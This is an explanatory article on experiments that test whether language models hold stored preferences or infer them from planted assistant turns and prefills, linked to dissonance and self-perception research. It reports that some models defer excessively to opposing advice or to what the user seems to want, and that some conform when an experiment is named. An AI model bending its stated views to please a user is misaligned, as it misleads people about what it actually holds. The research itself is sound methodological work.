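# Experiments that test whether a language model reports stored preferences or infers them from its own conversation

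## The question and the experiments on people behind it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Companies train such models to answer as an assistant, and people ask the assistant about its preferences, such as which of two tasks it would rather do or which side of a dispute it finds convincing. The answers may come from a disposition that training fixed in the model, or the model may infer them from its own earlier replies in the conversation. Researchers have developed experiments to distinguish these two sources, partly by borrowing from social psychology.

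In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to choose between indie video games, which small studios make, and blockbusters. In a new conversation, it chose indie games. The researchers then built another conversation and inserted a reply, written as if by Claude, that chose blockbusters. When the user in that conversation asked for one final answer, Claude went back to indie games, saying that they take more creative risks and often feel more personal. On some other questions, it kept the choice that the researchers had written for it.

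The preference for indie games held across different wordings of the question. Wang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, write 1,527 two-way questions, asked the model under test each one in seven phrasings, and kept only those on which it made the same choice all seven times. This shows that the choice is repeatable but not that the preference is strong, since a model with a slight leaning could also choose the same option every time.

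A model's weights hold what it carries from one conversation to the next. They are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model. Within a conversation, the model works from its context window, the text it can take in when producing the next piece of its reply. The conversation appears there as a series of turns, each labeled as the user's or the assistant's. The blockbuster message was a planted turn, an assistant message that the experimenter writes and places in the history as if the model had produced it. A fresh conversation has no earlier turns and no saved memory. The baseline for a question is the distribution of the model's answers over many fresh conversations.

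An experimenter can also step in halfway through a reply. A prefill is text at the start of the model's reply, which the model then has to continue. Wang and colleagues did this with roughly the first 25 words of an answer in praise of blockbusters, and separately with a passage of reasoning, each cut off in mid-sentence. In their example of the half-written answer, Claude finished the praise and then added that its own perspective leaned toward indie games. (They use "prefill" for the planted turn as well, which is wider than the usual sense among developers.)

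### Four explanations for one answer

Claude's return to indie games is what one would expect from a stored preference, meaning a disposition fixed in the model's weights that favours one option before a conversation begins. The disposition need not be specific to indie games. A general leaning toward small and inventive things would be enough.

Suppose instead that Claude had kept to blockbusters. One possible explanation is self-inference, in which a model treats its own earlier turns as evidence of what it believes. Claude could have concluded that it likes blockbusters because the assistant had just chosen them. Another is a general context effect, a shift caused by the content of text in the conversation, whoever its stated author is. The planted turn also argued for blockbusters, and the same paragraph might have moved the answer just as far if the user had pasted it in from a magazine.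 A third is compliance, which means stating a view because the other party appears to want or expect it. The user answered the blockbuster message with "Got it", and a model trained to please might therefore keep to that answer.

Compliance could equally have pushed Claude the other way, because a request for "one final answer" can sound like a hint that the last answer was unacceptable. Wang and colleagues can check for this because they also planted turns that argued for the model's usual choice, then asked the same follow-up question.

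More than one of these can operate at once. A weak stored preference may survive a planted turn in some runs and give way to self-inference in others, while the arguments in the turn and the user's tone can also affect the answer. Training also shapes how far a model follows its earlier turns or its user, so all of these effects depend in a sense on the weights, but only a stored preference settles the favoured option before the conversation starts.

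### Dissonance and self-perception

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance, when two of their cognitions do not fit together. A cognition is any piece of knowledge, including knowledge of one's own behaviour. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Dissonance* that most research has looked at one way of relieving this discomfort, which is changing an attitude to match an act.

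In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) used dissonance theory to predict that people paid to say the opposite of what they believe should change their opinion more for a small payment than for a large one. In the theory, total dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D is the sum of everything that clashes with the statement and C is the sum of everything that fits with it, such as a reward for making it. A bigger reward raises C and so lowers the dissonance, which should leave people with less reason to change their opinion.

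Students at Stanford spent an hour on two dull tasks, loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them one dollar, and others twenty, to tell the next participant (actually an accomplice) that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards every student rated the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The control group, who had told nobody anything, gave an average rating of −0.45. The students offered twenty dollars averaged −0.05, and those offered one dollar averaged +1.35. Each group had 20 students, and the one-dollar group differed significantly from both others.

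The experiment was designed to limit compliance with the experimenter's wishes. The students gave their ratings to an interviewer who they believed was from a separate study, and who did not know which group they were in. The experimenter did say that most people found the tasks interesting, but everyone heard this, so it cannot explain the difference in ratings between students paid one dollar and those paid twenty.

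Daryl Bem accepted findings of this kind but disputed that discomfort caused them. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* (Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024) quotes the two propositions of his self-perception theory. The first is that people come to know their own attitudes partly by inferring them from their behaviour and its circumstances. The second is that when internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", a person is in the same position as an outside observer. On this view, a student paid one dollar to praise the peg task concludes that it cannot have been so bad, while a student paid twenty dollars can explain the praise by the money. Self-inference in a language model is the same idea, with the transcript in place of behaviour.

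To support the theory, Bem used a procedure called interpersonal simulation, in which observers who know only what a participant did, and under what conditions, judge what the participant's attitude must be. If their judgments match the participant's own report, the participant may have used only the information the observers had. A match is suggestive at best, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Bem also did not allow a mismatch to count against the theory. Greenwald (1975) pointed out in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* that Bem could always reply that the observers had received the wrong information.

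Greenwald mainly criticized two experiments designed to decide between the theories. Both drew people's attention to their original opinion, one before they wrote an essay against it and the other after. According to dissonance theory, this should sharpen the conflict and produce more change of opinion, whereas Bem's theory 
implies less change because people have a clear internal cue. The results of one experiment fit Bem's theory better and those of the other fit Festinger's, but Greenwald objected that either theory could have predicted either result. Dissonance theory can also predict less change, because a clearly remembered opinion may resist it. Self-perception theory can also predict more, because an observer who sees a priest long known for opposing legal abortion carrying a placard in favour of it may infer an especially strong conversion. Greenwald concluded that no experiment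 on cognitive effects alone would settle the dispute, but left open that physiological evidence might bear on it. Researchers who run such a study on a model face the same temptation to explain any result after the fact, so it helps to write down the predictions first.

*Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) proposed that both theories are correct, but in different situations. It held that self-perception explains attitude change when people endorse a position they find acceptable, and dissonance explains it when they endorse one they reject. In the experiment behind this proposal, some participants could blame any tension on an outside stimulus. These participants did not change their attitudes after endorsing a position they rejected, but they still did after endorsing one they found acceptable.

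The evidence for dissonance has weakened since. Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay, often with only about 20 participants per condition. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, repeated that design with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. One group wrote an essay against their own view after a reminder that they could decline, a second was simply told to write one, and a third wrote freely on a neutral topic. Writing against their own view significantly changed participants' views, but the freedom to refuse made no significant difference. Buttlar and colleagues put the change at about one point on a nine-point scale in both groups that wrote against their own view. Critics have replied that participants who felt freer changed more, though they found this only by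 reanalysing the data afterwards.

The lack of an effect of choice is hard to reconcile with dissonance theory, and arguably with Bem's theory too, since people should learn little about their own opinions from an essay they were told to write. People may simply have been persuaded by the arguments they had to think up. Such persuasion is close to a general context effect, and it is hard to separate from self-inference in human writers because they are exposed to arguments they produced themselves.

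### Choice blindness

The essay writers had actually written their essays, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

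Participants immediately noticed 46 of 354 such swaps, or 13 per cent. Counting every form of detection, including remarks in an interview at the end, they detected no more than 26 per cent. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the wrong face had. Others fitted the original face, as when a participant said a solemn woman was smiling, so the first choice still affected some explanations even when the participant missed the swap. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

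*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a follow-up that tested whether a swap also changes people's preferences, beyond going unnoticed. Participants chose a second time from the same pairs of faces. They picked their original choice again 93 per cent of the time when there had been no swap and 56 per cent of the time when there had been one. The swap clearly changed some people's later choices, but the 56 per cent may include both people who still preferred the first face and people who had noticed the swap.

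The same chapter describes an experiment by Sharot and colleagues that is even closer to a planted turn. Participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to see, but the screen had shown them nonsense words. They then saw two real destinations, with a star beside the one they had supposedly picked. They raised their rating of that destination, and their rating of the other did not fall. Because they had made no real choice that a hidden preference could have guided, their belief that they had chosen must have raised the rating. Researchers have since tried the card trick on language models by presenting the rejected option as the chosen one.

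### What an experimenter can do to a model

A person can make a first choice only once, which has made the effects of choosing hard to measure. For decades psychologists studied these effects by asking people to rate some objects, choose between two with similar ratings, and rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rose. But a choice also reveals a liking that the first rating measured badly, and researchers routinely excluded participants whose choice contradicted their ratings. A 1956 study by Jack Brehm excluded 21 per cent of participants for this reason. Johansson and colleagues, following a criticism by Chen and Risen, explain that the remaining participants had tended to like the chosen object more from the start, so the gap between the two objects' ratings could widen even if choosing changed nothing.

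With a model, the experimenter can return to the point just before the choice and rerun the conversation with the choice, without it, or with its opposite. The weights do not change between runs, so nothing carries over. Answers can still vary because models usually generate words partly at random, so the baseline has to be a distribution of replies rather than a single reply.

An experimenter can easily erase the model's memory of a conversation by leaving it out of the next request. Anthropic describes its interface for developers as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. An optional beta feature keeps a conversation between requests and expires five minutes after the last one, so leaving it off ensures a clean baseline. The closest human comparison is amnesia. Psychologists have reported that choosing shifts preferences in amnesic patients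 too, but research on such shifts relies mainly on the method that Chen and Risen criticised.

An experimenter can rewrite a model's earlier turns in a text editor, whereas Johansson and colleagues needed sleight of hand. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. The interface merges consecutive turns with the same role label, so an assistant message planted directly after a real one does not remain a separate turn. Anthropic also notes that models without support for prefills return an error when they receive one. Suspicion is also a problem, as it was at Stanford, where Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of five students who had guessed that the payment was the point of the study. Models can sometimes recognise that they did not write a planted turn, which makes that turn poor evidence of what they believe.

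An experimenter with access to a model's weights can also read its internal states. The model computes a large set of numbers, called activations, to produce each word, and the experimenter can train a probe (a simple classifier or regression) to estimate a quantity such as a preference from them. Festinger and Bem had only ratings to argue over. Activations are a different kind of evidence, closer to the physiological measures that Greenwald exempted from the stalemate, and an experimenter can record them before the model answers.

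## What each explanation predicts

Stored preference, self-inference, a general context effect and compliance can all lead to the same answer, so an experiment has to compare answers across several conditions. The comparison is easier in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), a scale on which each influence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If a model picks its usual option in 80 per cent of fresh conversations, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.39. Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and negative log-odds mean that the model favours the other option.

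A simple model treats the log-odds of the usual option as a sum of four terms:

log-odds = S + C + O + U

S is the effect of preferences stored in the model's weights. C is the effect of the content of any text planted in the conversation. O, for ownership, is an extra effect that occurs only when that text carries the model's own role label. U is the effect of what the user seems to want. In a fresh conversation with a neutrally worded question, only S is left.

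If a stored preference alone determines the answer, planted text has no effect. If the text acts only as general context, C affects the answer but O is zero, meaning the text has the same effect under either label. If the model infers its preference from its own conversation, O must differ from zero. If the model is complying, its answer follows U.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the model with the 80 per cent baseline reads a passage that argues against its usual option. It still picks that option 70 per cent of the time when the passage arrives in a user message, but 45 per cent of the time when the passage appears as its own earlier turn. The log-odds of picking the usual option are 1.39 at baseline, 0.85 with the user message and −0.20 with the model's own turn. The passage's content therefore accounts for a change of −0.54, and its ownership for a further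 −1.05, or about two thirds of the total.

Percentages would make some similar effects look different. An ownership term of −1.05 takes a model from 50 per cent to 26 per cent, but from 95 per cent only to 87 per cent. A researcher who compared percentage points might conclude that ownership matters less for strong preferences, even though the term is the same in both cases.

The example also assumes that the user's message reveals nothing about what the user wants, which is unlikely if the user has just pasted in an argument for one side. If compliance accounts for −0.30 of the first drop, content accounts for only −0.24, and the ownership term grows to −1.35 because the planted turn reached 45 per cent without compliance. The user can limit this problem by saying that the passage comes from a website and that they have no view on it. The experimenter can also measure U directly by keeping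 the passage fixed and changing only the user's reaction to it, from approval to disapproval.

### Do the terms really add up?

Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect a sum, because the log-odds of a hypothesis after some evidence equal the log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) applied a formula based on this rule to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They filled the model's context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered questions as a narcissist would, for example, then measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same character. On data not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured results across five sets of questions.

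Their evidence term grew more slowly than the number of examples, so we should expect ten planted turns to have less than ten times the effect of one. The examples were all assistant turns, so the term combines C and O, and we can't tell from it how much the label contributed.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, varied ownership and outside opinion separately. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. In the next turn, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place, along with advice supposedly from another language model, and answered again. It changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. They also fitted a statistical model, much like the sum above, to results from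 a set of general-knowledge questions. It had terms for initial confidence, advice and a visible first answer, and all three contributed.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o are harder to explain by adding separate effects. Without advice, the model changed its answer 35.2 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 0.7 per cent when it was visible. With opposing advice, it did so 87.9 and 83.8 per cent of the time. Seeing its own answer therefore lowered the log-odds of a change by about 4.3 without advice, but only 0.3 with opposing advice. Some of this gap may come from averaging over easy and hard questions and over advice of differing reliability. Still, measuring the effect of ownership in only one of these settings would give a poor estimate for the other, so it is safer to test whether the effects interact than to assume that they add.

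Supporting and opposing text may also need separate terms. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence after opposing advice 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, but raised it after supporting advice only 1.10 times as much. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential, but note that deference alone should also have exaggerated the effect of supporting advice.

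### Why an ownership effect is still ambiguous

An ownership effect shows that more than the content of the text matters. It does not establish self-inference, because a model may treat text with the assistant's label as more reliable than other text. In the latitude experiment, seeing the first answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it when the researchers said it came from another language model. Gemma changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the original effect to a drive for self-consistency. But they also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which was a reason to give that answer little weight. A question about latitude also has a correct answer, so an earlier reply can be evidence about the city without revealing anything about the model's attitudes.

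Role labels also matter when the content is plain arithmetic. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other conditions, they added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in a memory block. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It explicitly rejected the claim in 60 per cent of cases when the copy was in a user message and in 86.7 per cent when it was in the memory block. The gain from the best external label was significant in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, each tested on 30 problems.

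These gains overstate the effect of the label, because the models saw the claim twice in the external conditions and once in the comparison condition. Chen and colleagues partly controlled for this with Qwen2.5 72B by putting the second copy in brackets or other markers with no role attached. Setting the claim apart in this way produced some of the gain, and the role label added more.

The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so their silence did not mean they had accepted the claim. Similarly, a model may leave a planted opinion unchallenged and still choose against it, so an experiment should measure the final choice as well as any objection.

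Chen and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which most models trained to follow instructions trusted a user's assertion over the assistant's. An ownership effect on preferences could therefore be larger or smaller than it looks, depending on how much the model generally trusts text labelled "user" or "assistant". Moving factual claims between the two labels gives an estimate of that trust, although it may not be exactly the same for matters of taste.

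An even simpler possibility is that the model continues a pattern from its training text, in which a speaker who praises something usually keeps praising it. The model could continue the assistant's side of a conversation this way without treating the earlier praise as evidence of an attitude. To distinguish this from self-inference, an experiment needs to keep the wording of the earlier turn the same but change what it is evidence of.

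### The discounting test

An experiment can vary why the model produced its earlier turn. EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)* explains that, in Bem's theory, people attribute forced or well-paid behaviour to the pressure or the money. A model that infers its preferences from its earlier turns should therefore infer less about them from a turn it was ordered to produce.

The experimenter plants the same passage in two conversations, one in which the user asks the model to write about whichever option it likes and one in which the user tells it which side to take. In the invented example, suppose the free version again gives 45 per cent and the ordered version gives 62 per cent, or log-odds of 0.49. The ownership term then shrinks from −1.05 to −0.36. Neither a general context effect nor general trust in the assistant's label predicts this change, because the passage and the label are the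 same in both conversations.

The order may reveal which side the user prefers. Compliance would then push the answer further toward the ordered side and hide some of the discounting. The user could instead say that a coin toss decided the side, which still takes the choice away from the model but doesn't suggest that the user prefers either side. The experimenter should also include the instruction in a conversation where the passage comes from the user, to see whether the instruction alone moves the answer.

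Experiments in which GPT-4o wrote essays with more or less freedom rely on the prediction that attitudes change less when the writer has less freedom. A positive result would count against a pure context effect, but it would not distinguish self-perception from dissonance, since dissonance theory also predicts less attitude change when someone has a good outside reason to act. A negative result would be hard to interpret because, in the replication across 39 laboratories, freedom to refuse made no significant difference to how far people changed their views. A model whose attitudes change just as much when it has less freedom may therefore be no less humanlike.

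### The slope test

The discounting test measures how a model uses its history. Another test checks whether the stored preference remains after the history is edited. The experimenter takes many questions with baselines of different strengths, gives each one the same kind of edited history, then plots the log-odds after the edit against the log-odds in fresh conversations and fits a line.

If the stored preference survives and the edit adds a constant push, the line has a slope near 1. For three questions with baselines of 60, 80 and 95 per cent, the total shift of −1.59 from the worked example lowers the rate at which the model picks its usual option to 23, 45 and 80 per cent. The model now favours the other option on two of the questions, but the order of the preferences and the distances between them on the log-odds scale are unchanged. If the history has overwritten the preferences, the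 model picks its usual option at about the same rate on all three questions, and the slope is near 0. A slope in between could mean that every preference has weakened, or that some replies follow the baseline while others follow the history.

A slope near 1 is compatible with strong self-inference, because self-inference may produce the constant shift. Bem's theory also allows a slope above 1, because the history should shift weak preferences further than strong ones, which increases the distances between them. This difference between weak and strong preferences has to appear in log-odds, because on the percentage scale any constant shift looks larger near 50 per cent.

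Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence in the first answer still predicted whether a model would change its mind after they accounted for the advice and for whether the first answer was visible. The slope test looks for the same kind of tracking, but with preferences instead of facts. The study's coefficient for initial confidence, 1.14, is not comparable to a slope of about 1 in that test, because the study entered confidence as a probability instead of log-odds. It also found a sharp threshold at an initial confidence of 0.92 when the first answer was hidden and the opposing advice was described as 60 per cent accurate. The model usually changed its answer below that threshold and usually kept it above. A straight line would miss such a jump, so the plot is worth checking before relying on the slope.

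Noise in the baseline lowers the slope, which can be mistaken for overwriting. With 20 fresh conversations, the standard error for a question that gets the same answer 80 per cent of the time is about 0.56 on the log-odds scale. If the questions' true log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, noise of that size lowers a true slope of 1 to about 0.76. With 200 conversations, the standard error falls to 0.18. Plotting a second batch of fresh conversations against the first gives the slope to expect when nothing has changed.

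The choice of questions can also make the slope hard to estimate. An answer that never varies has infinite log-odds, and a study that keeps only perfectly stable questions has little variation in baseline. Where a developer can read the probability that the model assigns to each option, that probability is a better measure than a count of replies. Bigelow and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues used such probabilities, though the latter could not obtain them for OpenAI's o1-preview.

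### Simulated participants built on rival theories

Precise predictions help only if rival theories predict different results. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, turned three theories of attitude change into programs and ran them through classic experiments. The simulated participants had names, personalities and memories, and Google's Gemma 2 generated each participant's next action. Before each action, the program prompted the model with a series of questions specific to the theory.

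The Festinger agents listed their attitudes and beliefs, looked for a contradiction with their behaviour and picked a way to resolve it. A second group followed the psychologist Elliot Aronson's theory that dissonance arises only from contradictions that threaten people's view of themselves as moral or competent. The Bem agents asked what kind of person they were, what kind of situation they were in and what such a person would do. Minimal agents had none of these steps.

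The agents took part in three experiments. In Brehm's experiment, they chose between rated items, and the choice was either hard (the items had similar ratings) or easy. They also turned pegs, as in Festinger and Carlsmith's study, and were paid $5 or $200 to praise the task. The third was a 1975 experiment by Comer and Laird, in which people waited to eat a dead worm and most still ate it when the experimenter finally offered a harmless alternative. The researchers ran 50 simulations in each condition.

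| | Original | Festinger agents | Aronson agents | Bem agents | Minimal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating of chosen item, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in rating of chosen item, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of pegs, small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of pegs, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
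| Enjoyment of pegs, control | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm after expecting to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm when free to choose from the start | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

Agents built on each of the three theories produced the main pattern in every experiment, so the pattern is not evidence for one theory over the others. The Bem agents came closest to the original figures for the peg and worm experiments, but this is weak evidence for Bem's theory, because Matyas and colleagues had adjusted the agents and the scenes by hand until the known effects appeared. In early runs, some agents treated the peg task as a form of meditation, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it tedious. They also had to tell the agents that $5 was a small amount. Under the Festinger agents' instructions, no act with a large outside reward counted as dissonance,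 which builds much of the payment effect into the program. The researchers present this tuning as part of their method and claim only that each mechanism is sufficient to produce the effects.

The theories did give different results when the agents first wrote about a personal value. The Aronson agents then changed their attitudes less whatever the value was, while the Festinger and Bem agents changed theirs less only if the value was relevant to the task. A prediction on which the theories disagree is more useful for choosing between them than three on which they agree. Here too, though, the writing exercise at first increased how much attitudes changed, contrary to the prediction, and the researchers revised the scenes until attitude change fell. This is close to Greenwald's complaint that either theory could be made to fit either result. An experimenter can guard against this by finalizing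 the prompts on one set of questions and testing the predictions on another.

The minimal agents rated the pegs higher after agreeing to praise them, and the size of the payment made little difference. Either a general context effect or self-inference without discounting would produce this result. The large human replication found a similar one.

### Controls for every design

A model's answer can depend on features of the question unrelated to its preferences. Many models, for instance, favour the first option in a list or a particular letter. Such a habit would appear in the baseline, persist after the history is edited and produce a slope near 1, just as a stored preference would. The experimenter should therefore present each pair in both orders, average the two log-odds and use different wordings before and after the edit. Changing the letters between the planted turn and the final question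 also helps, because a model that merely repeats "B" will then not choose the planted option.

Kumaran and colleagues also checked for copying by asking Gemma which of two numbers was even and replacing its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was shown its own answer. It must have reread the question, at least in most cases.

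Experiments need several paraphrases of each question because the wording can matter more than the effect under study. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) describes work by Pagliaro on eleven biases in eight models. For most of the biases, differences between phrasings were the main source of uncertainty. Many effects were significant when the analysis treated every reply as a separate observation but failed a stricter test that compared whole phrasings.

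The same issue arises with repeated replies to one question. Suppose a study collects 50 replies to each of 20 questions. If replies to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. The analysis should therefore cluster standard errors by question, treating all replies to a question as a group. A simple way to do this is to resample whole questions, with all their replies, and see how much the result varies. Collecting more replies per question makes each baseline more precise, but showing that a finding holds for other questions requires adding more questions to the study.

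Many of the predictions above are that nothing will change, and a non-significant result is not enough to confirm them. An equivalence test checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin the researcher chose in advance. With a margin of 0.2 in log-odds, the effect counts as negligible if its 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. An estimate of −0.05 passes if its interval runs from −0.12 to 0.02 but fails if it runs from −0.50 to 0.40, even though neither result differs significantly from zero. When Kumaran and colleagues credited the first answer to another model, they inferred the absence of a bias from a p-value above 0.1. The small difference of 1.9 percentage points supports them better than the p-value does, but an interval around it would have shown how large an effect they could exclude.

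Refusals need their own category. In Bose's experiments, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between two groups in up to 23.8 per cent of cases. The rate varied widely between conditions, so leaving the refusals out would mean comparing different selections of replies. The software at first recorded the refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognise the curly apostrophes in the model's apologies.

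### When a model recognises the experiment

Language models are trained on text about Festinger, Bem and choice blindness, so a model might reproduce a famous result because that text describes how participants are expected to behave. Bose tested this with several classic experiments. The prompt either named the experiment or presented the same task as routine work. Each framing used either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure.

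One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which people judge the length of lines after several others have given the same wrong answer. When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in 120 replies. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group 83.3 per cent of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. When strings of symbols replaced the lines, the figure was 39.2 per cent. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either version.

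Naming the experiment also produced a framing effect, in which the model preferred a guaranteed outcome more when the prompt described it as a gain than as a loss. The gap was 2 percentage points without the name and 62 with it. It rose to 79 points in an invented scenario, so the model was not just repeating textbook figures, but it could still have been applying what it had learned about framing experiments in general.

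The name may work as an instruction rather than a reminder, since the word "conformity" describes the expected behaviour. Giving the model the name of the wrong experiment would help to settle this, but Bose did not try it. Bose also did not check whether a model can recognise an unnamed experiment from its structure. The confidence intervals do not account for repeated use of the same items, though correcting for this is unlikely to eliminate a jump from 0 to 83.3 per cent. Recognition is also not always enough to produce the expected effect. Matyas and colleagues ran minimal agents through the peg experiment in nearly its original form, and the agents still did not show the payment effect.

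For a study of preferences, the safest course is to leave out psychological terms, avoid pegs, photographs of faces and other familiar props, and compare the results with those from a version that names the experiment. Invented options, however, could make a model look wholly dependent on its conversation history, because it would have no stored preferences about them. Bose also gave gpt-oss-120B arbitrary numbers before asking it to estimate quantities. The numbers had no effect on its estimates of real quantities that it knew, but it adopted them almost exactly when the quantities were invented. Using familiar options in an unfamiliar task avoids both this problem and the problem of the model recognizing the experiment.

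### Predictions for each design

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies. In practice, several may apply at once, and then the size of each shift matters more than whether it occurs.

| Design | Stored preference | Self-inference | General context effect | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in fresh conversations | Same lean across wordings | No lean, as there are no earlier turns | Lean varies with the wording | Lean follows hints in the question |
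| Plant an opposing turn | Answer stays at baseline | Answer moves toward the planted turn | Answer moves toward the planted turn | Answer moves only if the user seems to approve |
| Move the same text from assistant to user | No change | Shift shrinks | Shift stays the same | Shift grows if the text looks like the user's view |
| Have the user order the planted turn | No change | Shift shrinks | Shift stays the same | Shift grows if the order reveals a wish |
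| Compare answers after an edit with baseline strength | Slope near 1 | Slope near 0 | Slope near 0 | Slope near 0 |
| Swap the model's choice | Model returns to its first choice | Model adopts the swapped choice as its own | Answer moves only as far as the added text would move it under any label | Model accepts the swap because the user asserts it |
| Fix the transcript and change the internal state that carries the preference | Answer follows the changed state | Answer follows the transcript | Answer follows the transcript | Answer follows the user's apparent wish |
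| Train in a preference and ask in a new conversation | Trained preference appears | Trained preference does not appear | Trained preference does not appear | Appears only if the question hints at it |
| Read a preference probe before and after an edit | Reading stays the same and predicts the answer | Reading moves with the model's own turns | Reading moves with text under either label | Reading stays the same while the answer changes |

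## Measuring a preference in fresh conversations and testing whether shifts reset

Most of these tests compare an answer with the model's baseline, so an error in the baseline distorts every later result.

### Building the baseline

Researchers usually measure a preference by making the model choose between options. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values that language models express, researchers described two states of the world as options A and B and asked the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. For most experiments, they sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, the default level of randomness in a model's word choice. They also swapped the order of the options, then fitted utilities to the combined choices.

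The wording and the labels should vary too. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) showed seven open models every pair from sets of 50 items, in four wordings and both orders, with random labels in place of A and B. Covering each combination of wording and order once takes eight conversations per pair, or 9,800 for the 1,225 pairs in a set. A study of 20 questions needs only 160, so researchers can repeat it many times.

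If a model gives the same answer in all ten repeats, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate of giving that answer still extends down to 69 per cent. With an open model, the researcher can instead read the probabilities of the two labels at the point where the answer begins. The two should add up to nearly 100 per cent. If "A" gets 6 per cent and "B" gets 2 per cent, A is three times as likely as B, but the model would write something else, such as a refusal, 92 per cent of the time. This method also leaves out any reasoning the model would have done before it answered.

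Each question needs its own conversation because behaviour can persist between turns. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) put series of questions to three open models. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90 per cent of the time after refusing the previous one and 33 per cent after answering it. The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, so part of this gap may reflect runs of requests that any model would refuse.

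The researcher also needs a rule for deciding which items to keep. Wang and colleagues kept a question only if the model made the same choice in all seven phrasings, which left between 346 and 673 of their 1,527 questions, depending on the model. A model that answers at random passes this rule only 1.6 per cent of the time, but a model that favours one option 80 per cent of the time passes only 21 per cent of the time. The rule therefore discards most of the moderate preferences that the slope test needs, so a looser rule is better for that test. With any rule, the researcher should select items on one batch of answers and estimate the baseline from another, because items selected for stability will look more stable in the first batch than they are.

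### When a position bias looks like a preference

Suppose a model has no preference between tea and coffee but picks whichever comes first 88 per cent of the time. If all seven phrasings mention tea first, the model chooses tea all seven times in 41 per cent of cases, and researchers would record a stable preference for tea. With eight phrasings, four in each order, the chance of eight identical choices falls to about one in 4,000. Wang and colleagues did not require their paraphrases to reverse the options, so some of their items may have passed as stable preferences because of option order.

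Reversing the order of the options exposes a model's bias toward one position, but averaging the results can hide it. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no rule-governed answer, 40 times each, half in each order. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 runs, even though the options were swapped in half of them. Testing only one order would have shown a unanimous preference, while averaging both would have shown an even split, the same result as for a model that finds the options equally good.

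The results depended heavily on how Opus was accessed. Through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, it mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 61 per cent of the dilemmas, compared with 39 per cent through the developer interface and 22 per cent through that interface with reasoning switched on. An indifferent model would do this on about 34 per cent of the dilemmas by chance, so only the 61 per cent figure is clearly a sign of bias towards one letter.

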